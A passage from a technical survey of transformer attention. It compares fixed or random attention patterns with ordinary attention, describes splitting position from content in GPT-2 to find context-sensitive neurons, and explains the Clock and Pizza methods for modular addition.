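Translation quality depended on moving information between positions within each language, but hardly on whether the text determined the routes. On English to Romanian, You and colleagues measured 33.0 BLEU with ordinary attention, 32.9 with fixed patterns, and 27.0 with no attention within either language. The MLP layers also seemed to matter more when the patterns were fixed. Removing them from four-layer models lowered BLEU by 1.8 with ordinary attention and by 3.2 with fixed patterns. This supports, to some extent, the view that fixing the routing moves text-dependent computation elsewhere in the model, although the evidence comes from one language pair.

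### One pattern for every text, trained or left random

*Synthesizer* (Tay, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) gave each head a table of random scores and applied softmax to it, so the head had the same attention pattern on every text. Training adjusted the table in one version and left it at its random values in the other.

| Task | Ordinary attention | Fixed pattern, trained | Fixed pattern, left random |
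|---|---|---|---|
| English to German (BLEU, higher is better) | 27.67 | 27.27 | 23.89 |
| Predicting text (perplexity, lower is better) | 38.21 | 40.60 | 50.52 |

Training the pattern closes about four fifths of the perplexity gap between random and ordinary attention. Patterns trained to predict text came to favour nearby tokens. A test with random patterns can therefore greatly understate how well fixed routing can work.

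On GLUE, the collection of language tests that Hassid and colleagues drew on, trained fixed patterns lowered the average score from 83.5 to 75.1. Most of the drop came from tasks with two sentences, although the score for judging whether a single sentence is grammatical (CoLA) also fell, from 53.1 to 41.2. Accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) fell from 76.9% to 59.2%, while accuracy on film reviews fell only from 92.2% to 91.2%. Tay and colleagues point out that the model receives both sentences as one text, so its attention has to compare them. They also could not replace cross-attention in most cases.

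### Random weights are not a random pattern

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, compared a standard transformer with three simplified models on a wider range of tasks. One had fixed random MLP layers, and the other two, Frozen-QK and MixiT, had simplified attention. Only MixiT has input-independent routing.

*Frozen-QK* keeps the query and key matrices at their random starting values and trains everything else. For tokens with residual-stream vectors x and y, the attention score is still the dot product of xW_Q and yW_K, up to scaling, so it changes with the text as x and y do. Training can also adjust these vectors so that tokens that should attend to each other get a high score under the random matrices. A two-layer Frozen-QK model formed an induction circuit this way.

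*MixiT* has no queries or keys. Each head gets a random table W before training, and its pattern on every text is

A = I + W − W̄

The identity matrix I gives each token a weight of 1 on itself, and W adds a small random weight on every token. Subtracting W̄, the average of the random weights for each reading token, makes that token's weights sum to 1. Some weights are negative, which is impossible with softmax. The values, MLP layers and token vectors train normally.

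Only the MixiT results therefore show what a transformer can learn with fixed routing. Frozen-QK instead shows that a model can learn text-dependent routing without training the matrices that compute it.

| Task | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, up to 30 pairs | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| k-hop induction | 99.99% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Modular addition | 100% | 100% | 100% |
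| Ten-digit addition | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Bracket balancing | 95.8% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Yelp review sentiment | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| Educational web text (Fineweb-edu), log perplexity | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |

Retrieval is a lookup task like the one in *Zoology*, but with only one partner to recall per sequence. MixiT's 11.2% accuracy is no better than guessing. Each sequence is equally likely to have any number of pairs from 1 to 30, so picking one of its partners at random would be right about 13% of the time.

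The k-hop task chains several such lookups. In "adcada", the first hop from the final "a" leads to the "d" after the previous "a", and the second leads to the "c" after the previous "d". MixiT's 48.6% is harder to interpret because the score from guessing depends on the number of different symbols.

If the web text figures are natural logarithms, perplexity is about 21 for the standard model, 24 for Frozen-QK and 59 for MixiT, so MixiT's perplexity is nearly three times the standard model's.

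### Known places, totals and places named by the text

MixiT succeeds on tasks where the relevant information is always in the same positions, or where only a total matters. Ten-digit addition is the first kind. In 1234567890 + 2345678901, the last digit of the answer depends on the tenth digit of each number, and these digits are in the same two positions in every problem. A fixed mix can combine them, and an MLP layer can learn that 0 and 1 make 1. Carries come from the columns to the right, which are also in fixed positions. Modular addition is similar, since a constant pattern can combine the two numbers and the MLP can compute the answer from the result.

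A model can often classify sentiment by roughly adding up the evidence from the words in a text, without selecting any particular word. A review that contains "delicious" and "friendly" is probably positive wherever those words appear.

Retrieval is different because the text itself says where to read. Both of these sequences end by asking for the partner of K:

| Sequence | Answer | Place of the answer |
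|---|---|---|
| K 5, M 8, P 2, K ? | 5 | Token 2 |
| M 8, P 2, K 5, K ? | 5 | Token 6 |

A head that always reads token 2 gets the first sequence right but wrongly outputs 8 for the second. A head that reads all three partners equally outputs their average, 5, for both. That happens to be correct, but the head would also output 5 if the question were about M or P. An induction head can find the answer in either position.

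Dong and colleagues say MixiT fails because a fixed mix is linear in its input, whereas finding a match is not. But only the mixing step is linear, and MixiT also has non-linear MLP layers. In principle, a fixed pattern could copy the whole sequence into the last token's vector, and a large enough MLP could search it there. This might be practical for three pairs, but for 30 the vector would have to store 30 keys and 30 partners separately, and the MLP would need separate weights to check each position, while an attention head uses the same weights for all of them. MixiT's accuracy did fall rapidly as the number of pairs grew. Lookup is therefore possible with fixed routing, but it requires such a large vector and MLP that models of ordinary size fail to learn it.

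Models seem to rely much less on text-dependent routing to remember facts from training. Dong and colleagues had small models memorise 262,144 random associations. The standard model learned all of them, while Frozen-QK learned 69% and MixiT 67%. Letting the attention pattern respond to the input added only two points, so most of the standard model's advantage over MixiT must have come from training the query and key matrices. A model with ordinary attention but frozen MLP layers learned 19%, although it had about half as many trainable parameters.

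### How random patterns can combine into a useful one

It may seem surprising that a random pattern can pick out the tenth digit of a number. A single head can't do this, but several heads together can, because training can add and subtract their outputs. Suppose two heads read two tokens with these fixed weights:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Head B | 0.4 | 0.6 |
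| 2 × A − B | 1.0 | 0 |

If the value and output matrices double what head A delivers and subtract what head B delivers, the layer as a whole reads only token 1. Doing this exactly with more tokens requires more heads. The layer's combined routing is then far from random, though it is still the same for every text.

This fits the effect of adding heads to MixiT. On bracket balancing, accuracy rose from 77.9% with 4 heads to 81.7% with 16, 89.4% with 64 and 91.8% with 256. On ten-digit addition, accuracy was only 34.7% in a version with 16 heads and 100% with the best settings, which used 64. Dong and colleagues offer a related explanation, that more heads give the MLP layers more patterns to select from depending on the input. On Yelp reviews, the number of heads made no difference, as one would expect if a rough total is enough for that task.

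Interpreting individual heads also requires care when routing is fixed and random. Each head's attention pattern is completely known, but it gives almost no information about what the layer reads. That information is in the value and output matrices.

### Longer texts and mixed stacks of layers

Fixing the pattern raised perplexity by only 6% for Tay and colleagues, when they trained the pattern, but it roughly doubled perplexity in the models of Xue and colleagues, whose fixed patterns also came from trained query and key matrices. The length of the texts is a likely reason. The first test used a collection of separate sentences, while the second used passages of up to 2,048 tokens. Xue and colleagues also measured perplexity with less context, here for patterns computed from random vectors:

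| Tokens of context | Ordinary attention | Fixed in every layer | Fixed in every second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 69.9 | 107.1 | 72.4 |
| 512 | 47.8 | 89.6 | 49.4 |
| 2,048 | 38.1 | 84.8 | 39.3 |

Lengthening the context from 128 to 2,048 tokens lowers perplexity by 45% with ordinary attention but only 21% with fixed attention patterns. Distant text is useful mainly when a model can find the relevant part of it, such as an earlier mention of the same name.

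Most of this difference would not have shown up on multiple-choice tests. With fixed patterns, average accuracy on seven of these tests fell from 51.9% to between 48.0% and 50.0%, still above the 39.9% expected from guessing. But accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell almost to zero.

Attention that responds to the text does not always outperform fixed attention. In another version, Xue and colleagues computed the queries and keys in every layer from the tokens' starting vectors, before any context had been added. Attention then depended on which words were in the text, but perplexity was 79.9, about the same as with fixed patterns. A plausible explanation is that the model couldn't form induction heads, which need keys that record what came before each token. A key computed from the token alone can't contain that information.

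Mixing fixed and ordinary layers also worked well in a larger model. With 1.7 billion parameters, perplexity was 27.6 with ordinary attention in every layer, 54.9 with fixed patterns in every layer, and 28.0 when ordinary and fixed layers alternated. In the 500-million-parameter model, perplexity was still around 40 when only 6 of the 24 layers had ordinary attention. When only the last layer had ordinary attention, the model could not predict the final word of any passage.

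Xue and colleagues suggest that the ordinary layers stabilise the network by keeping attention scores from growing too large. The fixed and ordinary layers may also do different jobs. In an induction circuit, for example, a fixed layer could supply the previous-token head and an ordinary layer the induction head. This is a guess, but it would explain why fixed layers that do badly alone are useful when combined with ordinary ones.

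Xue and colleagues also deleted the fixed layers from the trained mixed models, and perplexity rose above 10,000. They take this as evidence that the fixed layers contribute. However, the deletion also removed those layers' MLPs, and removing half the layers would ruin almost any trained network.

### Finding the right fixed pattern can be hard

Even when a single attention pattern would solve a task for every input, ordinary training may not find it. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) show this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. Their models were given a row of random bits and had to produce a second row. Each new bit was 1 if the sum of certain bits in the first row was odd, and 0 if it was even. The positions of those bits were the same in every sequence. For example, the first new bit might always depend on the second, seventh and eleventh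 bits. The right attention pattern therefore depended only on position.

With rows of 16 bits, a one-layer transformer could learn the task when each new bit depended on three bits in the row. When each new bit depended on eight, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps. With rows of 32 bits, it almost always failed unless each new bit depended on either one bit or all of them.

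The number of possible patterns helps explain this. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose 8, and about 600 million ways to choose 16 out of 32. Knowing only some of the relevant bits also doesn't help. If three random bits count, two of them give no information about whether the sum is odd. In most language tasks, by contrast, reading one of two helpful words usually improves a prediction a little.

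To check that the routing was the obstacle, Baherwani and colleagues raised the attention scores of the correct bits. The model with eight relevant bits then learned the task in under 1,000 steps. They also tried MLP-Mixer, which mixes tokens with a trained table of weights instead of queries and keys. It learned the task about ten times faster than the transformer. But it did worse on a task where each cell depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row, probably because it had to learn the same local pattern separately for each position.

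Routing can also be the last part of an ability that a language model learns. Baherwani and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of models with published checkpoints from throughout training. The ability to repeat a string appeared suddenly, as some heads began to attend to the previous token or the token to be copied. The researchers recorded the attention patterns of 16 heads on a prompt, using a checkpoint from just after the ability appeared, and imposed them on the preceding checkpoint. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model's values and MLP layers could already use the right routing. The researchers caution that context-dependent patterns, such as those of induction heads, may be learned differently from the positional patterns in their artificial tasks.

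### What a model can learn and what it does learn

Dong and colleagues propose using MixiT's score as a litmus test for whether a task requires reasoning about the context. A high score shows that a task can be solved without text-dependent routing. A low score is less conclusive, because fixed routing can do much better when its patterns are trained instead of random, or when the model has more heads. If the researchers had tested MixiT with only four heads, bracket balancing would have looked like a task that fixed routing handles poorly.

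Neither result shows how an ordinary transformer solves the task. MixiT and the standard model both get 100% on modular addition, but the standard model may still have learned to use attention that depends on the numbers, even though the task doesn't require it. In the translation experiments, models with fixed attention patterns within each language translated about as well as ordinary ones. Yet when You and colleagues examined an ordinary model, some of its heads, especially in the decoder, often attended to words well beyond the neighbouring ones.

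## Splitting position from content in the first layer of GPT-2

MixiT had fixed routing by design. In an ordinary trained head, attention usually depends on both position and content, and an analyst who can separate the two may be able to treat one as fixed. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, did this for six heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small, then used the model's weights to find neurons that respond to the topic or style of a text. This study, which is separate from the one by Gibson, Cui and Reddy, is probably the best evidence that stable routing can make a circuit easier to read.

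### A positional factor and a content factor

Because GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token vector, each first-layer key is also a sum, of a content part E and a position part P, if we ignore normalisation for the moment. For a reading token with query q, the score for token i is (q·P(i) + q·E(xᵢ)) / √d. Softmax exponentiates the scores, and the exponential of a sum is a product:

exp(score) = exp(q·P(i) / √d) × exp(q·E(xᵢ) / √d)

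The first factor depends on where token i stands, and the second on which token it is. Dividing the positional factors by their total gives a set of weights that Gibson calls the head's positional kernel. It is the attention pattern the head would have if every token in the text were the same. Writing posᵢ for the kernel and cᵢ for the content factor,

attention to token i = posᵢcᵢ / Σⱼ posⱼcⱼ

In the invented example below, the fourth token is reading. Text B is text A with its first and third tokens swapped.

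| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional factor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Positional kernel | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Text A: content factor | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | |
| Text A: kernel × content | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Text A: attention weight | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Text B: content factor | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | |
| Text B: kernel × content | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
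| Text B: attention weight | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |

The kernel is the same for both texts, but the attention patterns differ. Token 2 is the same word in the same position, yet its weight falls from 0.125 to 0.1 because the softmax denominator rises from 1.6 to 2.0. The other earlier tokens affect the weight on token 2 only through this denominator. If it were constant, an analyst could work out what each token contributes without looking at the rest of the text.

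Normalisation makes the split inexact because GPT-2 rescales every vector to a standard length before attention, and the original length depends on both the token and the position. Gibson approximates that length, which works because the token and position vectors are nearly at right angles (their cosine similarity is below 0.15) and the length changes only slowly with position. On 100 random web texts, the reconstructed attention patterns typically differed from the real ones in where they placed about 5% of the attention. Some other models, such as T5 and those using ALiBi, add a number for distance directly to each attention score, so splitting their scores requires no such approximation.

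### Six heads with stable denominators

The kernels of the twelve first-layer heads come in three shapes. Some concentrate on the last few tokens, some spread almost evenly over the whole text, and some decay slowly. Gibson's analysis concerns six of the slowly decaying heads (0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10), which average over roughly the last 50 tokens. Their kernels keep nearly the same shape as the query token's position moves along the text, and depend only weakly on which token it is.

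A broad kernel tends to stabilise the denominator, because the denominator is then an average of many content factors. If the earlier tokens were independent draws from one distribution, its variance would be

variance of denominator = variance of c × Σ posᵢ²

For a kernel spread evenly over m tokens, the last sum is 1/m. Suppose the content factors have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The denominator then varies by about 22% if the kernel covers 5 tokens and about 7% if it covers 50. It also varies less when the dependence on content is weak, because the variance of c is smaller.

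Words in real texts depend on one another, so Gibson measured the denominators directly, with "the" as the reading token in the middle of 1,000 web texts. For each head, the denominators clustered around a common value, but the spread differed greatly between heads and was widest for heads 0, 6 and 8. These heads weight common function words differently from other words, and texts differ in how many function words they contain. Computer code gave unusual values for heads 6 and 8. How stable a denominator is therefore depends on the texts as well as the head, so it cannot be established from the weights alone.

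In these six heads, only the kernels and the denominators are nearly constant. The content factors still change the attention weights, so the patterns are not strictly input-independent. Nearly constant kernels and denominators are enough for the analysis, because a token's content factor depends on that token and the reading token but not on the rest of the text. An analyst can therefore count it as part of what the token contributes.

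### From six heads to a score for every word

Once the denominators are constant, the heads' effect on a neuron in the first MLP layer becomes a sum over the earlier tokens. The six kernels are similar, so Gibson replaces them with a single median kernel. The input to neuron j from all six heads is then approximately

Σᵢ posᵢ · sⱼ(xᵢ)

Here sⱼ(t) is a score for the vocabulary token t, summed over the six heads. Each head's term is the content factor of t times the effect of t's value on the neuron, divided by the head's denominator. The neuron receives an average of the scores of recent words, weighted toward the latest.

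Gibson finds neurons that respond to context as follows:

1. Fix the reading token as "the" and its position as 512, halfway through the longest text GPT-2 can process.
2. Run the model on one calibration text with a typical share of function words, and record the six denominators.
3. Calculate every token's score for every neuron from the weights.
4. Keep the neurons for which at least 20 tokens have a score above 5 in size, whether positive or negative.

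This selects at least 100 of the layer's 3,072 neurons, and most have a recognisable theme, such as astronomy, elections, computer code or role-playing games. Neuron 704 distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Its highest-scoring words include "favour", "centre" and "BBC", and its lowest-scoring include "favor", "center" and "Texas". The neuron was not active on the calibration text, so we cannot have learned what it responds to from that text.

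A more common way to interpret a neuron is to look for the texts that activate it most. According to an earlier forum post on this work, the top texts for neuron 704 are mostly price lists full of pound signs, so some automated methods label it a currency neuron. Pound signs are strong evidence of British English, but the full list of scores shows that they are only one of many kinds of evidence.

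The neurons' labels are less reliable than their scores. Gibson had the language model DeepSeek-R1 name each neuron's theme from the 50 highest-scoring tokens, told it to leave out neurons dominated by odd word fragments, and excluded several neurons that encoded offensive stereotypes. The scores describe only what activates a neuron. Neurons 300 and 704 have the same top tokens, but according to the forum post they write in opposite directions, so they may partly cancel.

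To measure accuracy, Gibson compared the predicted input from the six heads with the actual input on 1,000 random texts. The median correlation across neurons was 0.95, and the median share of variance left unexplained was 14%. With the best possible rescaling, a correlation of 0.95 would leave only about 10% unexplained, so some of the error is probably systematic. For example, the Bible has an unusual share of function words, and the method consistently underestimates the input to neuron 1710, which responds to religious texts. Calibrating on similar text should reduce this error.

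The comparison used only "the" as the reading token, so the accuracy for other reading tokens is unknown. It also left out the neuron's input from the other six heads and from the reading token itself. The result is still a short, testable description of six heads. These heads would produce almost the same sum for "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", so any difference in meaning has to reach the later layers some other way.

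### Large weights that hardly matter

Gibson's scores are products of matrices, and a large entry in such a product may not help the model. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied this problem at Anthropic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer without normalisation so they could multiply out each path through it. They also replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder, a network that imitates the layer using a larger set of features, each meant to have a clearer meaning than a neuron. This let them calculate direct weights between tokens, positions, features and predictions. The attention patterns still depend on the text, but the table of what a head writes when it reads a given token is the same for every text.

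Multiplying out the paths turns 2.9 million parameters into 331 million direct weights, which training cannot set independently. The table from each current token to each possible next token has 16.8 million entries, but it comes from two matrices with 2.1 million numbers between them. Adjusting one entry therefore changes others. Turner and colleagues call the direct weights that end up irrelevant or harmful interference weights. For example, when the model is completing "ACETYLCHOLINE" and has reached "IN", the largest direct weight from "IN" favours "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data.

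The researchers measured how much each weight affects the model's predictions and removed those with the least effect. Removing 70% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, 17 times the original number of parameters. Keeping only 1% made the predictions much worse. Removing interference is therefore not enough to make even this tiny model readable, and Turner and colleagues suspect that analysts need better units than tokens and transcoder features.

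One example shows how interference can mislead an analyst about position. A feature that is active on line breaks in computer code depends on attention to code tokens such as "public", while negative direct weights keep it inactive on most other whitespace. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions, but position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant total. An analyst who examined only one of these two paths would wrongly conclude that the feature tracks position in the text.

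The same caution applies to Gibson's scores. Some of the selected neurons had high scores mainly for odd word fragments, which may be interference of this kind. A good match with the neuron's actual input does not rule this out, because interference weights are part of the computation and an accurate approximation reproduces them. The themes are better evidence against interference, which is unlikely to give high scores to dozens of British spellings and place names.

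### Combining heads across layers

Fixed patterns also let an analyst combine heads in different layers. Elhage and colleagues show that when one head reads values written by an earlier head, the pair acts as a single "virtual" head:

combined pattern = A₂A₁
combined value-output matrix = (W_O W_V)₂ (W_O W_V)₁

Suppose each head in a pair puts 0.8 of its attention on the previous token and 0.2 on the current one. Their combined pattern puts 0.64 on the token two back, 0.32 on the previous token and 0.04 on the current one. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back, perhaps because pairs like this already carry information from there. If both patterns are fixed, the combined pattern is fixed too, so it can be calculated once for all texts of the same length.

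GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers and 380,160 such sets of three. Elhage and colleagues tested whether pairs matter in a two-layer model without MLP layers. They froze the attention patterns and compared the loss when information could pass through only one head with the loss when it could pass through two. The pairs made little difference, although the researchers speculate that pairs matter more in larger models.

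This simplification works only when the first head affects the second head's values. If it affects the queries or keys, as in an induction circuit, it changes where the second head attends, and no product of two fixed patterns can represent that.

The non-linear MLP layers are a greater obstacle than normalisation, which an analyst can treat as a constant rescaling if it varies little. An analyst can multiply matrices up to the input of the first MLP, where Gibson's scores apply, but not through its neurons. A second-layer head may have a completely fixed attention pattern and still deliver values that depend on whether neuron 704 was active.

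### How much of the split survives in deeper layers

The first layer is the easiest case, because in deeper layers the outputs of earlier heads and MLP layers can mix position and content. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, measured how separate the two remain. At any layer, they split the vector at position t in text c into four parts:

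vector = overall mean + position part + text part + remainder

The position part is the average vector at position t over many texts, minus the overall mean. The text part is the average vector over all positions in text c, minus the overall mean. The remainder is what is left of each vector after subtracting the overall mean and both parts.

The table gives averages over all layers on web text. The relative size compares the position part with the whole vectors, after subtracting the mean, with each measured along the direction in which it is largest. The overlap is the cosine similarity between the position and text parts, which would be about 0.1 for random directions.

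| Model | How position enters | Relative size of position part | Overlap with text part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Learned position vectors | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| BERT | Learned position vectors | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM | ALiBi | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 | RoPE | 0.14 | 0.19 |

In GPT-2, the position part remains large beyond the first layer, occupies only about 11 of the 768 dimensions, and is nearly at right angles to the text part. These properties make the two parts easier to separate. BLOOM and Llama 2 add position inside the attention calculation instead of storing it in the residual stream, so their low figures don't mean that their heads ignore position.

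Splitting the query and key this way gives four terms in each attention score: position with position, position with content, content with position, and content with content. Song and Zhong plotted these terms separately for several GPT-2 heads. The position-position term explained attention to neighbouring tokens, and the content-content term explained how induction heads find a match. They also proved that if position and content directions barely overlap and the head uses only a few of each, the exponentiated score is approximately a product of four factors, each with its own weight matrix. Gibson holds the reading token constant and so needs only two factors.

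The remainder limits what this split can explain. Song and Zhong report that the remainder is not negligible and contains information about specific tokens. It can also contain positional information that averaging would miss. For example, a model may encode which sentence a token is in, but the third sentence might begin at token 20 in one text and token 60 in another, so averaging over texts at each position combines tokens from different sentences.

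A forum post on positional kernels estimated the kernels in GPT-2's later layers by averaging each head's keys over about 500 texts. Many heads in the second layer seemed to act almost purely as fixed, broad kernels. Local kernels were common in the third and fourth layers, and known induction heads had nearly uniform kernels, as expected of heads that search the whole text. The post treats these estimates only as a rough guide.

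### Why RoPE makes the split harder

In models with RoPE, the factorisation can fail even in the first layer. Each rotating pair of numbers in the query and key contributes a term of the form

κ cos(ωd + φ)

to the score, where d is the distance between the tokens and ω is the speed of rotation. The content of the two tokens determines both κ and φ. *LLM Biases* (2026) points out that this makes it difficult to isolate a clean positional factor. With one value of φ, the term might be largest for a token one place back, and with another, for a token three places back. No single kernel would then describe the head.

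In Gibson's extreme example, this could allow a head to look for copies of the current token at even positions and act as an induction head at odd ones. A preliminary study of the Pythia models, which use RoPE, did not rule this out. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* proposes an encoding that removes the content-dependent φ, but this does not help analysts understand existing models.

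RoPE models still show some evidence of separation, including beyond the first layer. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) splits the attention score into a term that does not depend on distance and a term that does, and calculates their relative size from the weights. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, induction heads tended to have a small distance term, whose rank correlation with induction behaviour ranged from −0.55 to −0.74. An analyst can therefore use the weights to identify heads whose scores hardly depend on distance. A large distance term is less informative, because it also depends on the content of both tokens and shows only that a head could use position.

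Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) tested what heads do when parts of a text swap places, in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*. A positional head keeps attending to the same positions, while a symbolic head follows the words. They prove that a head can do both on the same input only if its scores for the earlier tokens are nearly equal. In the Gemma-2, Qwen-2 and Llama-3 families, symbolic heads mainly used slowly rotating pairs of dimensions, and positional heads used faster ones. But the test texts consisted of 256 sentences such as "Alice likes the color Red". Swapping two of these doesn't change the sentence structure, so a head that follows structure could be mistaken for a positional one.

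A model can also learn to keep position out of its content vectors if its design handles position separately. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examined a model with multi-head latent attention, which compresses the information for keys and values into a short content vector and handles position in a separate rotary part. Halfway through the model's 24 layers, the content vector revealed much less about position than the residual stream did. The paper concludes that the model had learned to leave position to the rotary part. But compression may explain part of the result, because the content vector has only 128 numbers, compared with 512 in the residual stream, and it had also lost much of the information about which token it came from.

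## Modular addition with and without attention that responds to the input

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained the same small network twice on addition modulo 59, once with ordinary attention and once with constant attention. Comparing the two is one way to see where a computation goes when its routing is fixed. In this task, the numbers run from 0 to 58 and sums wrap around like hours on a clock. It does not require routing that depends on the input, since even MixiT can solve it with fixed random attention patterns.

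Both networks are one-layer transformers with four heads and an MLP layer of 512 neurons. They receive two tokens, a and b, and score every possible answer at the second token. Model B has ordinary attention. In Model A, every head gives both tokens a weight of 1, so it adds their value vectors whatever a and b are.

Each network learned to place the numbers on several circles, each with a different whole number k that sets the spacing between consecutive numbers. The number a has the coordinates (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, where w = 2πk/59. A clock face is the same arrangement with 12 numbers and k = 1, so consecutive numbers are 30 degrees apart.

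### Clock: multiplying coordinates to add angles

On a clock face, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. Their angles add up to 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, the position of 2. So 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12.

A network has coordinates instead of angles, so it needs two trigonometric identities to do this:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

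The coordinates of 8 are (−0.5, −0.866) and of 6 are (−1, 0). The identities give (0.5, 0.866), the point at 60 degrees. The network then scores each candidate answer c by the dot product of this point with c's position. This score equals cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this method, which Zhong and colleagues call Clock, in a transformer trained on addition modulo 113. It multiplies coordinates of a by coordinates of b. Attention can produce such products because a head multiplies each value by a weight that can depend on the other number. If the weight on a is 0.5 + 0.1 cos(wb) and the value at a is cos(wa), the head's output contains the term 0.1 cos(wa) cos(wb), which a constant weight cannot produce.

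### Pizza: averaging two points and doubling the angle

Model A's attention can only add the two vectors. Half their sum is the midpoint between the two points on the circle, and the halving makes no difference to the method. The midpoint is

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| from the centre. Its direction is half the sum of the two angles, or the opposite direction if that cosine is negative. For 8 and 6, the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.433), which is 0.866 from the centre at an angle of 210 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 420 degrees, which again points to 2.

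Doubling also works in the negative case. The numbers 1 and 9 are at 30 and 270 degrees, so half the sum of their angles is 150 degrees, but their midpoint is at 330. Doubling 150 gives 300, the position of 10, and doubling 330 gives 660, which is the same direction. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, which is why Zhong and colleagues call this method Pizza.

Doubling an angle is a non-linear step, so in Model A the MLP layer has to do it. Zhong and colleagues show that absolute values are enough, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). From a midpoint (x, y), the MLP layer can calculate

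α = |x| − |y|

β = (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2

For 8 and 6, these are 0.317 and 0.612, and the point (α, β) lies at about 63 degrees. This is slightly off, but 2 is still the nearest answer, because its neighbours are at 30 and 90 degrees. The score for each answer is approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the Clock score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre.

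### Opposite numbers and extra circles

Pizza fails when two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8. The first pair should give 8 and the second 10, but the MLP layer receives the same point for both. Clock does not have this problem because its products keep the result on the circle.

With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but the midpoints of the most nearly opposite pairs are only 0.027 from the centre. Model A handles this by using several circles. Its three main circles have k = 17, 3 and 44, and the table shows what happens to 4 and 30 on each.

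| k | Steps between 4 and 30, out of 59 | Distance of midpoint from centre |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 29 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 19 | 0.53 |
| 44 | 23 | 0.34 |

The first circle gives almost no information about this pair, but the other two are informative. When Zhong and colleagues reduced Model A's number vectors to a single circle, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles, Model A reached 91.4% and Model B reached 100%.

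Each main circle in Model A also has a companion with twice the spacing. On a clock face with double spacing, 1 and 7 both land at 60 degrees, so their midpoint is as far from the centre as possible. The opposite direction, 240 degrees, is the position of their sum, 8, on the original face. Likewise, 2 and 8 both land at 120 degrees, and the opposite direction is the position of 10. A negative weight on the midpoint therefore favours the right answer without any non-linear step. The companions matter little by the end of training, since removing them only lowered Model A's accuracy to 99.7%.

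### Evidence for two methods

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the methods apart.

| | Model A (constant attention) | Model B (ordinary attention) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Gradient symmetry is the average cosine similarity between the gradients of an answer's score with respect to the vector for a and the vector for b. Constant attention almost guarantees a high value, because the MLP layer receives little more than the sum of the two vectors. The measure is therefore weak evidence about what the MLP layer does with that sum.

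Distance irrelevance is more informative. It measures how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. Model A's low value means the difference largely determines the score, as the extra factor in the Pizza formula predicts.

When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of Model A's main circles at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the model's output scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

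The complete output is less clear. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, examined another network with constant attention and found that the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in its full output, compared with 86% for Pizza. The reason is that most neurons also respond weakly to a circle with double spacing, which adds a term proportional to

−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c))

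For opposite numbers, w(a − b) is 180 degrees, so the first cosine is −1 and the term raises the score of the correct answer where Pizza is weakest. The total then depends much less on the distance between the numbers. So a network can use Pizza internally and still have an output that looks like Clock.

### Varying the amount of attention

Zhong and colleagues also trained networks whose attention was a mixture of the two kinds:

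pattern = α × ordinary pattern + (1 − α) × constant pattern

The attention rate α runs from 0 in Model A to 1 in Model B. Networks with vectors of 128 numbers learned Pizza at low rates and Clock at high ones, with a sharp change between the two. In wider networks, the change came at a higher rate. Zhong and colleagues suggest this is because extra width makes the linear layers more capable, while an attention weight remains a single number.

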